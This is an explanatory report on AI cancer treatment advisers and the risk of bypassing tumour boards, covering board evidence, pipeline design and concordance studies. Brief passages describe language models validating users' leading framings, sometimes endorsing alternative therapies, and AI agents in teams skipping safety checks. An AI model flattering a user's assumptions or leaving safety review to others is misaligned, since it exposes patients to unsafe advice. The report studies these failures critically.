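# AI treatment advisers that bypass tumour boards: accountability, automation bias and loss of clinical skill

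## What a tumour board does and how an AI adviser can bypass it

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and other staff recommend treatment for individual cancer patients. British hospitals call it a multidisciplinary team (MDT) meeting. The practice spread in England after a 1995 official report and became national policy in 2000 (NHS England, *Streamlining Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings*, 2020). Many other health systems now treat it as the standard way to plan cancer care.

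An AI treatment adviser is software that takes a patient's data and proposes a specific cancer treatment. It can do so in minutes, while most tumour boards meet once a week. This difference in speed makes it possible to bypass the board, meaning that AI advice leads to treatment without real discussion by the board. A board is also bypassed if it meets but signs the software's proposal without reading it, though not if it debates the proposal.

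### One patient's path

A 74-year-old man, for example, has a colonoscopy that shows a tumour in the rectum. His doctor takes a biopsy, orders a CT scan of the chest and abdomen and an MRI scan of the pelvis, and refers him to the hospital's colorectal board. Under NHS England's rules, the referring doctor is responsible for the accuracy of the information the board receives. A coordinator puts the man on the list for the next meeting and chases the results. The board needs the stage of the disease, the pathologist's diagnosis, any genetic test results relevant to treatment, his other illnesses, his performance status (a score for how active and self-sufficient a patient is), and his wishes, if known.

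At a typical British colorectal meeting, 11 to 20 people discuss 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026), a survey of 1,455 staff. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026) lists the usual core members as a surgeon, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist. For this man, the radiologist shows how deeply the tumour has grown and whether nearby lymph nodes look involved. The pathologist confirms the type of cancer and points out anything still uncertain. One pathologist in the British survey described telling the board that a biopsy report was not yet final, so that colleagues could plan a second biopsy and cancel it if the first proved conclusive. The surgeon judges whether an operation could remove the whole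 tumour and whether the patient would withstand it, and the oncologists consider radiotherapy or chemotherapy, before surgery or in place of it. A specialist nurse who has met him can tell the others how he lives and what he would find hard to accept.

Much of a tumour board's value comes from one specialty correcting another. A surgeon who planned to operate at once may agree to radiotherapy first when the radiologist points out that the tumour lies close to the planned edge of the resection.

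The chair states the recommendation and the coordinator records it. A board can only recommend treatment, as the Royal College of Radiologists' *Proposals for the reshaping of cancer services in England* (2025) stresses, because the patient must be present for the decision. The man then sees his surgeon or oncologist to hear the options, and they decide together. He may well refuse an operation that would leave him with a permanent stoma.

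The board's work can also be undone at this last step. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, reviewed 85 primary studies and found that boards tend to cover scans and pathology well but the patient's own perspective poorly. They also note that clinicians sometimes change a recommendation after the meeting, so the final plan is no longer multidisciplinary. A treating doctor can therefore already depart from the board's recommendation without any software being involved.

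### Whether boards improve care

Tumour boards do change treatment plans. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* (Kočo, Weekenstroo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 41 studies of colorectal, lung, prostate and breast cancer. In the 14 studies that compared plans before and after the meeting, the share that changed ranged from 1.6% to 58%. Weighted by number of patients, the average was 16.2% for colorectal cancer, 27.1% for prostate cancer and 53.2% for lung cancer. A changed plan is not necessarily a better one. Some of the spread probably comes from how firm the plans were before the meeting. In one colorectal study, the board changed 45.5% of tentative plans and 9.6% of definitive ones.

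Twelve of the studies found a significant survival benefit and three found no significant difference. However, none of the 41 studies randomised patients, and Kočo and colleagues graded the evidence as very low quality in 39 of them and low in the other two.

The reported effects can be large. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* cites a meta-analysis of 20 lung cancer studies with a hazard ratio of 0.63 for death, meaning that patients whose cases went to a board died at a rate 37% lower than the others. Figures like this very likely overstate the boards' benefit, because doctors do not choose at random which patients to refer.

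A Swedish study shows how much the apparent benefit of a tumour board depends on which patients it discusses. *Association of multidisciplinary team meetings and survival in gastric cancer patients* (Engborg, Hedberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,813 people with stomach cancer. Median survival was 12.0 months with a board recommendation and 5.9 months without one. But the patients without one were older and frailer, and 84.6% of them were diagnosed before 2014, when fewer boards were running. After adjustment for age, sex, performance status, stage, year and recommended treatment, the hazard ratio was 0.89. Some patients had also died before a board could have met, which biases the comparison in favour of boards. Excluding everyone who died within 17 days of diagnosis, the median wait for a board, raised the ratio to 0.92. Frailty not recorded in the register could explain part of the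 remaining difference. But adjusting for recommended treatment removes one of the main ways a board could help, so the true effect might also be larger.

Randomised trials have tested molecular tumour boards, which interpret a tumour's genetic profile to choose targeted treatment. The pooled trials give a hazard ratio of 0.73 for disease progression and 0.87 for death, though the 95% confidence interval for death, 0.76 to 1.01, just includes no effect. Retrospective studies of molecular boards found a larger benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.62 for death. Ordinary boards do different work, so none of these numbers applies to the man with the rectal tumour, but the gap between the trials and the retrospective studies is still a reason to discount the observational figures for ordinary boards. Ordinary boards probably help somewhat, but nobody has measured the benefit well, so the harm from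 skipping one is also uncertain.

### Caseload, missing data and two-minute discussions

The tumour boards that an AI adviser would displace are often hurried. Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017) covers 624 patient discussions at 24 meetings. The average discussion lasted three minutes, more than half lasted two minutes or less, and on average only three experts contributed. The number of discussions across the UK had grown by 20% a year since 2011, reaching 1.4 million a year.

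The pressure remains nearly ten years after those observations. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 survey, breast cancer boards typically discussed 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or one and a half to three minutes per patient. Staff who serve on three boards could spend 6 to 12 hours a week on meetings and preparation combined.

Tumour boards spend much of their time on cases that are not ready. In the same survey, 44% of respondents complained of referral forms with too little detail, 44% of repeat discussions of the same patients and 40% of missing pathology results. In one study in the review by Schweiger and colleagues, more than a third of cases had to be presented again because information was incomplete. In another, on ovarian cancer, surgeons contributed less at centres with a high caseload and little time for discussion, and patients there were less likely to have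 surgery. Some British respondents also described colleagues who join online and do other work during the meeting.

Boards are also expensive. In its 2025 proposals, the Royal College of Radiologists put their cost in England at about £600 million a year, a rough figure extrapolated from a 2014 estimate of £159 million, and called for half as many patient discussions. In the 2026 survey, 87% of attendees who responded agreed that boards ensure best practice, though people who volunteer for a survey about boards may care about them more than their colleagues do.

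### Protocols that already let cases skip discussion

Since 2020, English hospitals have had an official, non-AI way to reduce the number of cases their tumour boards discuss. Under NHS England's streamlining guidance, specialists in a tumour type agree on "standards of care" for points in the pathway where the right treatment is clear, and the regional cancer alliance signs these off. A patient who fits one of these standards stays on the board's list, but the board does not discuss the case.

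The conditions are strict, at least on paper. A consultant or specialist nurse from the core team must have seen the patient or otherwise assessed the case. Designated people must have reported on the pathology and scans, all other relevant tests must be complete, and someone must have considered the patient's known preferences. A named person or a small triage group then confirms that the standard fits. The case goes back for full discussion if there is any doubt or new information, or if the patient wants something other than the standard treatment. Every quarter the board reviews a sample of discussed and undiscussed cases to check whether sorting them differently would have changed the treatment.

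At Barts Health in London, a panel of a radiologist, an oncologist, a surgeon, a specialist nurse and a coordinator met for about an hour two days before the breast cancer board. The board's average list fell from 89 patients to 57, though part of the drop came from holding back cases with incomplete data. Southport and Ormskirk Hospital expected its bladder cancer protocol to take only around 15% of cases off the list, saving about ten minutes of meeting time a week. GM Cancer, which covers Greater Manchester, has a similar triage step that sorts patients into those who need discussion, those not yet ready for it and those who can follow a protocol.

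Only 46% of respondents to the 2026 survey knew of the guidance, and 13% of those reported full implementation. But pressure to reform tumour board meetings is growing. The government's National Cancer Plan for England took up the issue in February 2026, which the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed in *Cancer Plan reflects RCR priorities for improving cancer care* (2026). The King's Fund, a health think tank, has since warned that the plan will struggle to meet its 2029 waiting-time targets without urgent reform of this kind, according to Clinical Services Journal's *National Cancer Plan risks falling short, warns King's Fund report*.

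The hospital could introduce AI here without abolishing anything, and the minutes would look much the same. Someone already spends an hour listing the patients whom the board will not discuss, and software could do the sorting faster. Some staff want this. In free-text answers to the 2026 survey, respondents suggested AI for streamlining routine cases 84 times and for help with clinical decisions 123 times.

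### Five forms of bypass

In the plainest form of bypass, a hospital stops convening the board for some or all patients and treats them on the software's recommendation. Researchers have hardly studied this. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies, most of which used old cases to check whether the software agreed with a board, a guideline or actual practice. Patients with difficult cases could lose a good deal if the software replaced a well-attended board that gave those cases proper time, but elsewhere there may be no board to replace. *Multidisciplinary team meetings improve survival in patients with esophageal cancer* (Lindblad, Jestin and colleagues, 2024) found that 20% of 6,837 Swedish patients never had a board discussion, and the very old were among the most likely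 to miss out. For patients who would not get a board discussion, the fair comparison is between AI advice and the judgement of whichever doctor they happen to see.

A subtler form of bypass occurs when the board still meets but software decides which patients it will discuss, as a triage group does now. If the software mistakes a complicated case for a routine one, no specialist may look at it again until an audit, if then. Wu and colleagues list triage of routine cases among the reported benefits of such systems. They also include a model that sorted skin cancer patients by suitability for Mohs surgery, a technique that removes the tumour layer by layer. It matched the board's choice in only 45.1% of cases. That model chose between treatments, not which patients could skip a meeting, so the figure is only a caution about automated sorting. Without the software, routine cases would realistically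 go to a human triage panel working from a protocol, or get two minutes of the board's time at the end of a long list.

A board can also meet, see the AI's recommendation on the screen and approve it without examining it. Software that drafts a plan before the meeting, such as the system that the University of Oxford is piloting, makes this possible, although its designers intend the opposite. Such approval is the hardest form of bypass to detect because it is recorded like any other board recommendation. Boards already approve colleagues' plans this way, but a colleague has usually met the patient and can answer questions about them.

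Outside the large centres, a general surgeon or a hospital physician might treat on AI advice without referring the patient. The case for the software is strongest here, because the alternative may be a long journey, a long wait or an unaided guess. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a breast cancer study in which novice oncologists used Watson for Oncology, a treatment adviser from IBM. Their concordance, the share of cases in which their choices matched the reference recommendation, rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. The rise could reflect better decisions or just beginners following the program's advice. Even novice oncologists also have more training in cancer than a general surgeon or hospital physician.

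Finally, a patient may act on a chatbot's advice. Patients can't give themselves surgery or radiotherapy, so this will mostly mean refusing a recommended treatment, delaying it or taking something else alongside it. The man with the rectal tumour might put off surgery because a chatbot told him that radiotherapy alone would be enough. Patients already get such views from search engines, relatives and other patients, and a chatbot may be better or worse than these. If he instead asks his oncologist about the chatbot's answer, he hasn't bypassed the tumour board, and the answer may even improve their conversation.

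All of these arrangements carry three risks. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A surgeon who would have questioned a colleague's plan may accept the same plan from software, or may miss a problem because the software gave no warning.

Deskilling is the decline of a clinician's existing skill through reliance on a tool. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire the skill because the tool did the work from the start. Tumour boards are one of the places where junior doctors learn to weigh treatments against each other, so fewer discussions could leave them with less practice for when they have to overrule an AI adviser.

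Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Under the English guidance, the referring clinician remains responsible for the patient, and the board still oversees every case on its list. But neither can explain much about a recommendation that nobody in the hospital worked out.

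## How an AI adviser reaches a recommendation and which checks fall away

Most current AI treatment advisers use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce an answer word by word. Other software prepares the model's input and controls whether the doctor sees its answer. An error in the model or in this software can change the treatment.

In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, the Ukrainian researchers Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) describe an AI treatment adviser they tested at four regional cancer hospitals and with 37 surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors from general and rural hospitals. They concluded that it cannot replace a tumour board. The doctor gives the system a clinical guideline as a PDF, the patient's data and a question in ordinary language. The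 system turns all three into structured data, drafts a recommendation, and scores the draft before releasing it.

### From the patient's record to structured data

Software converts the guideline PDF into plain text and divides it into sections, paragraphs and tables. A language model then extracts each recommendation, the patients it applies to (by tumour site, stage and performance status, for example) and the strength of the evidence. The study used the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. These consist largely of flowcharts with footnotes, and conversion to plain text can easily separate a recommendation from the footnote that limits it. The doctor may also upload last year's version, or the guideline may recommend a drug that the hospital can't obtain.

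A language model also rewrites the patient's data in a fixed format, with fields for diagnosis, stage, performance status, other illnesses, earlier treatments and important laboratory results. Fixed rules then derive warnings from these fields, such as frailty or unsuitability for cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. This is a strength because the rules work as well for the last patient on a long list as for the first. But every later step uses this profile instead of the original record.

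Suppose the 74-year-old man with the rectal tumour had radiotherapy for prostate cancer nine years ago at another hospital, and the doctor entering his data does not know. (He could not have joined the study, which took only patients aged 20 to 60 with newly diagnosed cancer and no other serious illness.) The field for earlier treatments stays empty, so no rule produces a warning. The draft may well propose pelvic radiotherapy, which could be reasonable for a man who had never had any. The scoring step then compares the draft with the same incomplete profile and finds no conflict, and no later step can restore the missing fact.

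The system rejects any output that lacks the required format, but it accepts a wrong stage entered in the right field. Such errors are a realistic worry. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, cites a comparison in which ChatGPT 5.0 agreed with the tumour board on the stage of 77.0% of 599 patients. In early endometrial cancer, the two disagreed on 32.6%. The board may have been wrong in some of these cases. However, the model was given only written case summaries, without the scans, pathology slides or molecular data, so it could not correct an error in a summary.

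The information the doctor enters therefore matters a great deal. When the Ukrainian system worked without a board, preparing a patient's data took about 20 minutes and the decision took about two minutes, so most of the remaining human work went into the input.

The model converts the doctor's question in a similar way. It infers whether the question is about diagnosis, treatment or follow-up, what the treatment should achieve, and which constraints or preferences the wording contains. It also flags anything important that it can't infer reliably.

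### Drafting and scoring the recommendation

The system next selects the guideline recommendations whose criteria match the patient's profile. It sends them, with a summary of the patient and the question, to GPT-5.1 Thinking, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a preferred treatment, alternatives, the options it advises against, the guideline passages behind each option, and any uncertainties.

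Selecting guideline passages keeps the model's input short, but one wrong entry in the patient's profile can exclude the right recommendation. If the profile lists the man's stage III tumour as stage I, the model may never receive the passages on treatment before surgery. A draft may also cite a genuine guideline passage that does not apply to this patient, and a doctor who rarely treats cancer may not notice.

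A second call to the same model then acts as a critic, checking the draft against the patient profile and the selected guideline passages. It returns a list of problems, suggested corrections, and a score from 0 to 100% for how well the draft agrees with both. If the score is at least 80%, the system makes any minor corrections and releases the recommendation. If the score is lower, or if the critic reports a critical safety problem, the system withholds the advice and explains why. The doctor must then revise the case and run it again.

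The critic, a fresh call with instructions to look for faults, can catch some errors, such as a contraindication that is plainly in the profile but was overlooked in the draft. The author and the critic are the same model working from the same extracted data, though Ivashchuk and Hovornyan call this assessment independent. If GPT-5.1 has learned outdated information about a drug, or misreads a particular staging term, it will probably make the same error in both roles.

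The score is the model's own estimate of agreement with a guideline, not the probability that the treatment is right. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not report how often the system withheld advice or whether advice with higher scores turned out better, and they do not explain why they chose 80%. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.1 advised the study's patients, since the researchers stopped collecting board reports at the start of October and OpenAI did not release that version until November 2025. Agreement with a guideline is least informative for patients whom the guideline fits badly, and they are often the ones who most need a board.

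When the system requires a doctor to revise a case and run it again, a careful doctor might go back to the pathology report and correct the stage, as the designers intend, but a hurried one might just reword the case until the score reaches 80%. An auditor who checked the logs could discover this later, because the system records every score and every problem the critic finds.

### How the wording of a question changes the advice

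The critic does not receive the doctor's question, so it may not detect that a leading question shaped the draft. Language models tend to agree with what a user appears to believe. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency for 15 standard cancer treatments and 15 alternative ones, such as laetrile and colloidal silver. The researchers asked 14 models a fixed series of five questions, changing only a few words between versions. For example, the user asked whether a treatment was safe in one version and whether it was dangerous in the other.

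Some wordings went against the evidence, either by promoting an alternative therapy or by casting doubt on a standard one. Of these conversations, 14.4% (93 of 644) counted as unsafe, compared with 5.1% (32 of 628) when the wording agreed with the evidence. The rate ranged from 1.8% to 36.8% between vendors, so a hospital's choice of model could matter more than how its doctors phrase their questions. The 14 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced several.

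These percentages do not show how often a clinician would receive unsafe advice. The questions imitated patients, and the last one asked for promotional text for a blog, which a surgeon seeking advice on a rectal tumour would not request. Writing such text for an unproven therapy counted as a critical failure, and it occurred in 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure. However, another language model did the scoring, and in a pilot sample it gave the top rating to 69.3% of conversations, while human reviewers gave it to 47.7%. The true failure rates may therefore be higher.

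Doctors' questions contain assumptions too. "Which chemotherapy should he have before his operation?" assumes he should have both. At a tumour board, a colleague might answer that the man is too frail for either. In the Ukrainian pipeline, the software may record the operation as a constraint, and the model will then look for the best answer that includes the operation.

The effect may carry over to questions like this one, but that is only a guess. Kouzy and colleagues found a large difference for alternative therapies, where 15.4% of conversations were unsafe when the user promoted them and 1.6% when the user questioned them. For standard treatments, 13.4% were unsafe when the user expressed doubt and 8.7% when the user was in favour, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital could easily test this by giving its adviser the same case in several wordings and checking whether the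 recommended treatment changes.

### Simulated tumour boards

Some developers try to bring back the board's disagreements by simulating a board. In a multi-agent system, they instruct several copies of a language model, called agents, to act as different specialists, such as a surgeon, an oncologist and a radiologist. The agents exchange messages, and the system combines their responses into one recommendation. The output can closely resemble the minutes of a real meeting.

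Agreement among human specialists counts as evidence because they have different training, examined different material and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three specialists has a 10% chance of missing a contraindication. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they always miss the same cases, the chance is still 10%. For real colleagues, it is somewhere in between, since they hear the same presentation and may defer to a senior surgeon. For three copies of one model reading the same case summary, it is probably much closer to 10%.

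Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System*, built a simulated board of seven agents. Two play doctors, an oncologist and a radiologist. The other five play a nurse, a nutritionist, a rehabilitation therapist, a psychologist and a patient advocate. All seven run on the same model, Qwen-2.5-72B, and share a search tool for guidelines and research abstracts. The board has no surgeon or pathologist, although surgery is one of the seven treatments the agents rank.

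The system measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

W = 12 Σ(Rₖ − R̄)² / [N²(K³ − K)]

N is the number of agents, K is the number of treatments, Rₖ is the sum of the ranks that treatment k receives, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 when all agents rank the treatments identically and 0 when their rankings show no agreement. If W is 0.7 or lower, the system identifies the agents furthest from the group's average and prompts them to reconsider, for up to three rounds. Its training rewards a rise in W, penalises disagreement and separately rewards clinical quality.

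Han and colleagues report an average W of 0.823, but some of that agreement comes from pressure to agree. If only one agent detected a contraindication, it would be an outlier, and the system would prompt it to reconsider its answer. The simulation may still improve the answers. On benchmarks of medical questions and diagnostic cases, the full system was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a single agent. This is a reason to trust its answers somewhat more in general, but a high W for one patient adds much less confidence than the agreement of seven real specialists would.

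Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies, that other multi-agent systems have not consistently beaten strong single models. They argue that the value of such a system depends on whether the agents' communication produces new evidence or only repeats the model's earlier output.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, designed a simulated board for brain tumours with "pseudo-collaboration" in mind, their term for agents that repeat one conclusion of the underlying model and amplify an early error. The agreement can become circular. For example, a radiology agent might suggest that a tumour has grown, a therapy agent might plan for growth, and the summary might then cite the plan as support for the radiology finding.

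Their system keeps a ledger to prevent this. Agents enter each claim separately with a pointer to its evidence, and no claim can support itself through a chain of other claims. With the ledger and the other safeguards, the rate of unsupported consensus was 2.5%, compared with 7.9% without the ledger and 13.2% when the agents chatted freely. All the agents ran on the same model, so they could share a misreading that the ledger would not expose.

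Liu and colleagues also deleted a decisive finding from the record, like the missing radiotherapy in the example above. The system declined to give a recommendation in 84.2% of cases and gave a harmful one in 5.8%, compared with 3.9% when the record was complete. When they made one specialist agent submit a false claim, the rate of harmful recommendations was 6.1%.

These figures deserve little weight on their own. The cases came from public data or from experts who wrote them for the test. The paper also gives two rates of harmful recommendations, 6.8% and 11.7%, for what seems to be the same system without its final safety check, and its appendix still contains entries labelled as placeholders. Testing an adviser by deleting a decisive fact is still a good idea, and a hospital could do it with its own old cases.

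Agents in a team may also each leave a problem for the others to handle. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to check the finished product for safety problems. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the team a written safety specification did. The tasks were software development and consulting proposals, so the result is only suggestive for treatment advice.

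### The prostate case

For *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 611 patient cases from YouTube recordings of real tumour boards to test whether language models could reproduce the discussions. The models did so only partly. In one case, someone proposed a second course of radiotherapy to the prostate bed, the area where the prostate lay before surgeons removed it. The board dropped the proposal after the radiation oncologist identified an earlier radiation dose of 71.8 gray. After 32 turns of discussion, it settled on surveillance, guided by the doubling time of the patient's PSA, a blood protein that usually rises when prostate cancer returns.

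About 70 Gy is a full course of treatment. The bladder and rectum lie next to the prostate bed and absorb part of the dose, so a second full course can do lasting damage. The radiation oncologist was checking the proposed treatment against the patient's treatment history. The board presumably already knew that the patient had had radiotherapy, since the proposal was for re-irradiation, but the size of the earlier dose changed the plan.

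To reproduce this check, an AI adviser would need the dose, treated area and date of the earlier radiotherapy, perhaps from a report at another hospital, and the extraction step would have to preserve all three. The Ukrainian pipeline has a field for earlier treatments, but it could be filled with "radiotherapy, 2019", which omits the dose and treated area. The adviser would also need a rule, or reliable knowledge in the model, about how much more radiation the nearby organs can tolerate. If the dose were missing, the adviser would have to stop and request it. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan excluded patients with earlier cancer treatment or a relapse, so their study provides no evidence about cases like this one.

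The rule would not be hard to program, and software might apply it more reliably than people do. At this meeting, someone proposed the treatment before the dose came up. Noticing that the old report is missing and obtaining it are harder, and at a board both often depend on a specialist who knows what to ask.

Many boards would have less chance to catch the problem than those recorded. The recorded discussions lasted a median of 17 minutes, and hospitals probably choose which meetings to publish. The British discussions that Cancer Research UK observed lasted three minutes on average, which leaves little time for 32 turns.

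### The checks that a bypass removes

The table lists checks that a well-run tumour board makes and how much of each remains when one doctor uses a pipeline like the Ukrainian one without a board.

| Check | Who makes it at a board | What is left with the pipeline alone |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scans show what the report describes? | A radiologist who looks at the images | The written findings that the doctor enters |
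| Is the pathology result final? | The pathologist | The doctor's entry, in which a provisional result may look final |
| Does earlier treatment rule out the plan? | The radiation or medical oncologist | Fixed rules and the critic, if the profile contains the details |
| Can the patient withstand the operation, and can it remove the whole tumour? | The surgeon | The recorded stage, performance status and other illnesses |
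| Would the patient accept the treatment? | A specialist nurse or doctor who knows the patient | The treating doctor's own knowledge of the patient |
| Is a decisive fact missing? | Anyone at the meeting who thinks to ask | The model's uncertainty flags and the critic |
| Has the plan's author overlooked something? | Colleagues with different training | A second call to the same model |
| Can the hospital provide the treatment? | Staff who work there | The treating doctor |

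Several of these checks concern the facts of the case more than the choice of treatment. Of the 4,844 questions that Li and colleagues set aside for testing from the OpenTumorBoard collection, 1,284 asked a specialist to interpret a finding, 1,139 asked about a treatment recommendation, and 339 dealt with missing information that could change the decision. A pipeline that starts from a finished summary relies on somebody having already settled the questions about findings and missing information.

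One group in the Ukrainian study kept the tumour board. The board and the software each made a recommendation, and the board reviewed the case again if the two differed. This keeps the specialists' checks and adds a comparison with the guideline. It can still fail when both recommendations are based on the same faulty record, because the board doesn't review the case again if they match.

A doctor working alone in a general hospital has the fewest checks left. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan point out that such a doctor has no colleagues to discuss ideas with, which makes the software's advice much harder to evaluate. But for a patient whose case would never have reached a board, the guideline comparison and the automatic warnings may be checks that nobody would otherwise have made.

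## How often AI advice agrees with tumour boards

Losing a tumour board's checks would matter less if the software made the same recommendation anyway. Concordance studies measure how often it does. Researchers summarise cases that a board has already discussed, leave out the board's decision, and give the summaries to an AI treatment adviser. Raters then count how often the two recommendations match. The largest study, however, compares the software's recommendations with the treatment that patients received, not with a board's recommendations.

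The review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025) reports that agreement is commonly between 70% and 90%. Systematic reviews have found a much wider range. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* (Prabhakaran, Bell and colleagues, 2026) covered 34 studies with 3,513 patients and found concordance from 16% to 100%, with a high level of bias in a third of the studies. Wu and colleagues, who also included older kinds of software, give a range of 23.2% to 99%, though their tables contain lower figures, such as 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 on ten breast cancer patients. An average of these results would mean little, because the models are several generations apart and researchers have counted very different things as a match.

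### What counts as a match

*Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest recent rates of agreement. In this study at a hospital in Leshan, China, ChatGPT-5.2 chose the same option as the board in 119 of 125 pancreatic cancer cases (95.2%, 95% confidence interval 89.8% to 98.2%). The options were five broad categories of first treatment, and a match did not require the same drugs, dose or order of treatments.

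With categories this broad, the stage of the disease often determines the answer. ChatGPT matched the board for all 22 patients with metastatic disease, but for only 32 of the 36 whose tumours surgeons could clearly remove. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether ChatGPT did any better than a simple decision tree, because they didn't have one to compare it with. It may not have, since a decision tree called EasyOncology, one of the older systems that Wu and colleagues reviewed, matched the board in 99% of 1,873 prostate cancer cases, counting the options it listed as merely worth considering.

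The 125 patients were also a selected group. The board had discussed 269, and the researchers tested only untreated adults with a confirmed tumour and sufficiently complete records. They did not record why they left out the other 144. If ChatGPT had disagreed with the board on all of those, concordance across all 269 would have been 44%. Such complete disagreement is very unlikely, but the missing cases were probably harder on average, and a board eventually has to deal with them.

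Agreement falls when the question is more detailed, even with the same model and patients. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, which also tried AI advice in live meetings, covered 17 patients. Gemma 3, a small Google model, agreed with the board on whether to aim for cure or palliation in 16 cases, but its first-choice treatment matched the board's in only 6.

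ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded study of 106 patients at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India, covering 21 tumour sites. The board and ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-5) assessed each case in parallel. On the main question, they agreed fully in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Concordance is therefore either 55% or 88%, depending on whether partial agreement counts. Full agreement reached 84.6% for decisions about the aim of treatment. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement averaged 1.74 for those decisions and 1.40 for the choice of drugs.

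### Agreement beyond chance

A board and an AI adviser will agree on some cases by luck, and on many if most patients get the same treatment. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two raters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned cases at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

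Suppose two raters each put 90% of cases under "surgery" and 10% under "no surgery". By chance, both would choose surgery in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and no surgery in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 92% of cases, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called moderate agreement, and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

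*Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (2026), the Athens study of 599 patients, found that ChatGPT often disagreed with the board about the stage of early endometrial cancer. The two agreed on targeted therapy for 93.2% of patients, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56, presumably because most patients were not candidates for it.

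Kappa adds less when there are many possible treatments. Chance agreement is then rare, so kappa is close to the plain percentage agreement, as Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*. Kappa also doesn't measure how a disagreement would affect the patient.

### Colorectal and blood cancers

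*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) tested two Google models on 300 patients from a board in Ankara. Gemini 2.5 was given the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal guidelines with every case, while MedGemma 27B, a smaller model trained for medicine, was not. Across six treatment categories, Gemini matched the board in 85.0% of cases (κ = 0.79). MedGemma matched it in 70.3% or 73.5%, depending on a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Because only Gemini had the guidelines, the result does not show that general models perform better than medical ones.

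Two senior members of the board also judged the recommendations in detail, without knowing which model had produced them. They rated 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations as safe and considered those for the other patients, about 49 people, potentially risky or harmful. Because their own board had made the original decisions, they may have been too quick to judge different advice unsafe. However, the sample probably favoured the software. For 72.3% of patients the question was what to do after surgery, and only 21.3% had rectal cancer, so the 74-year-old man with an untreated rectal tumour would have been an unusual case.

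The best evidence so far is on blood cancers. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system called HemaGuide. The system turns ordinary clinical documents into a structured case, then follows a guideline flowchart, looks up similar patients among more than 2,000 earlier board cases, or interprets gene variants. At a second hospital, it agreed with the board in 81.8% of 555 cases. In a one-month silent trial, where it ran without influencing care, it agreed in 82.8% of 64 cases. The researchers found invented content in 2 of the 664 cases they evaluated.

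Those 64 patients were consecutive and unselected, which removes the main weakness of the pancreatic study. But an adviser that looks up past board decisions will partly copy the boards' habits, which raises concordance whether or not the habits are good. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026), HemaGuide also improved agreement with the board when the researchers ran six language models with and without it on 45 complex cases.

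### The low results

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions* (2025) compared ChatGPT's plans with a tumour board's for 102 patients. Two oncologists scored each plan from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed with it, and kappa compared the scores that each oncologist gave to the two plans. The kappas were low, at 0.211 and 0.376, but they do not measure how often ChatGPT and the board recommended the same treatment, because two quite different treatments could both have scored 5 and counted as agreement.

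One oncologist scored the board's plan higher in 36 cases and ChatGPT's higher in 7, while the other did so in 34 and 11. Both knew which plan came from the board, and this may have biased them in its favour. The researchers deliberately chose complex patients, such as those for whom the guidelines offer no clear path, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary patients.

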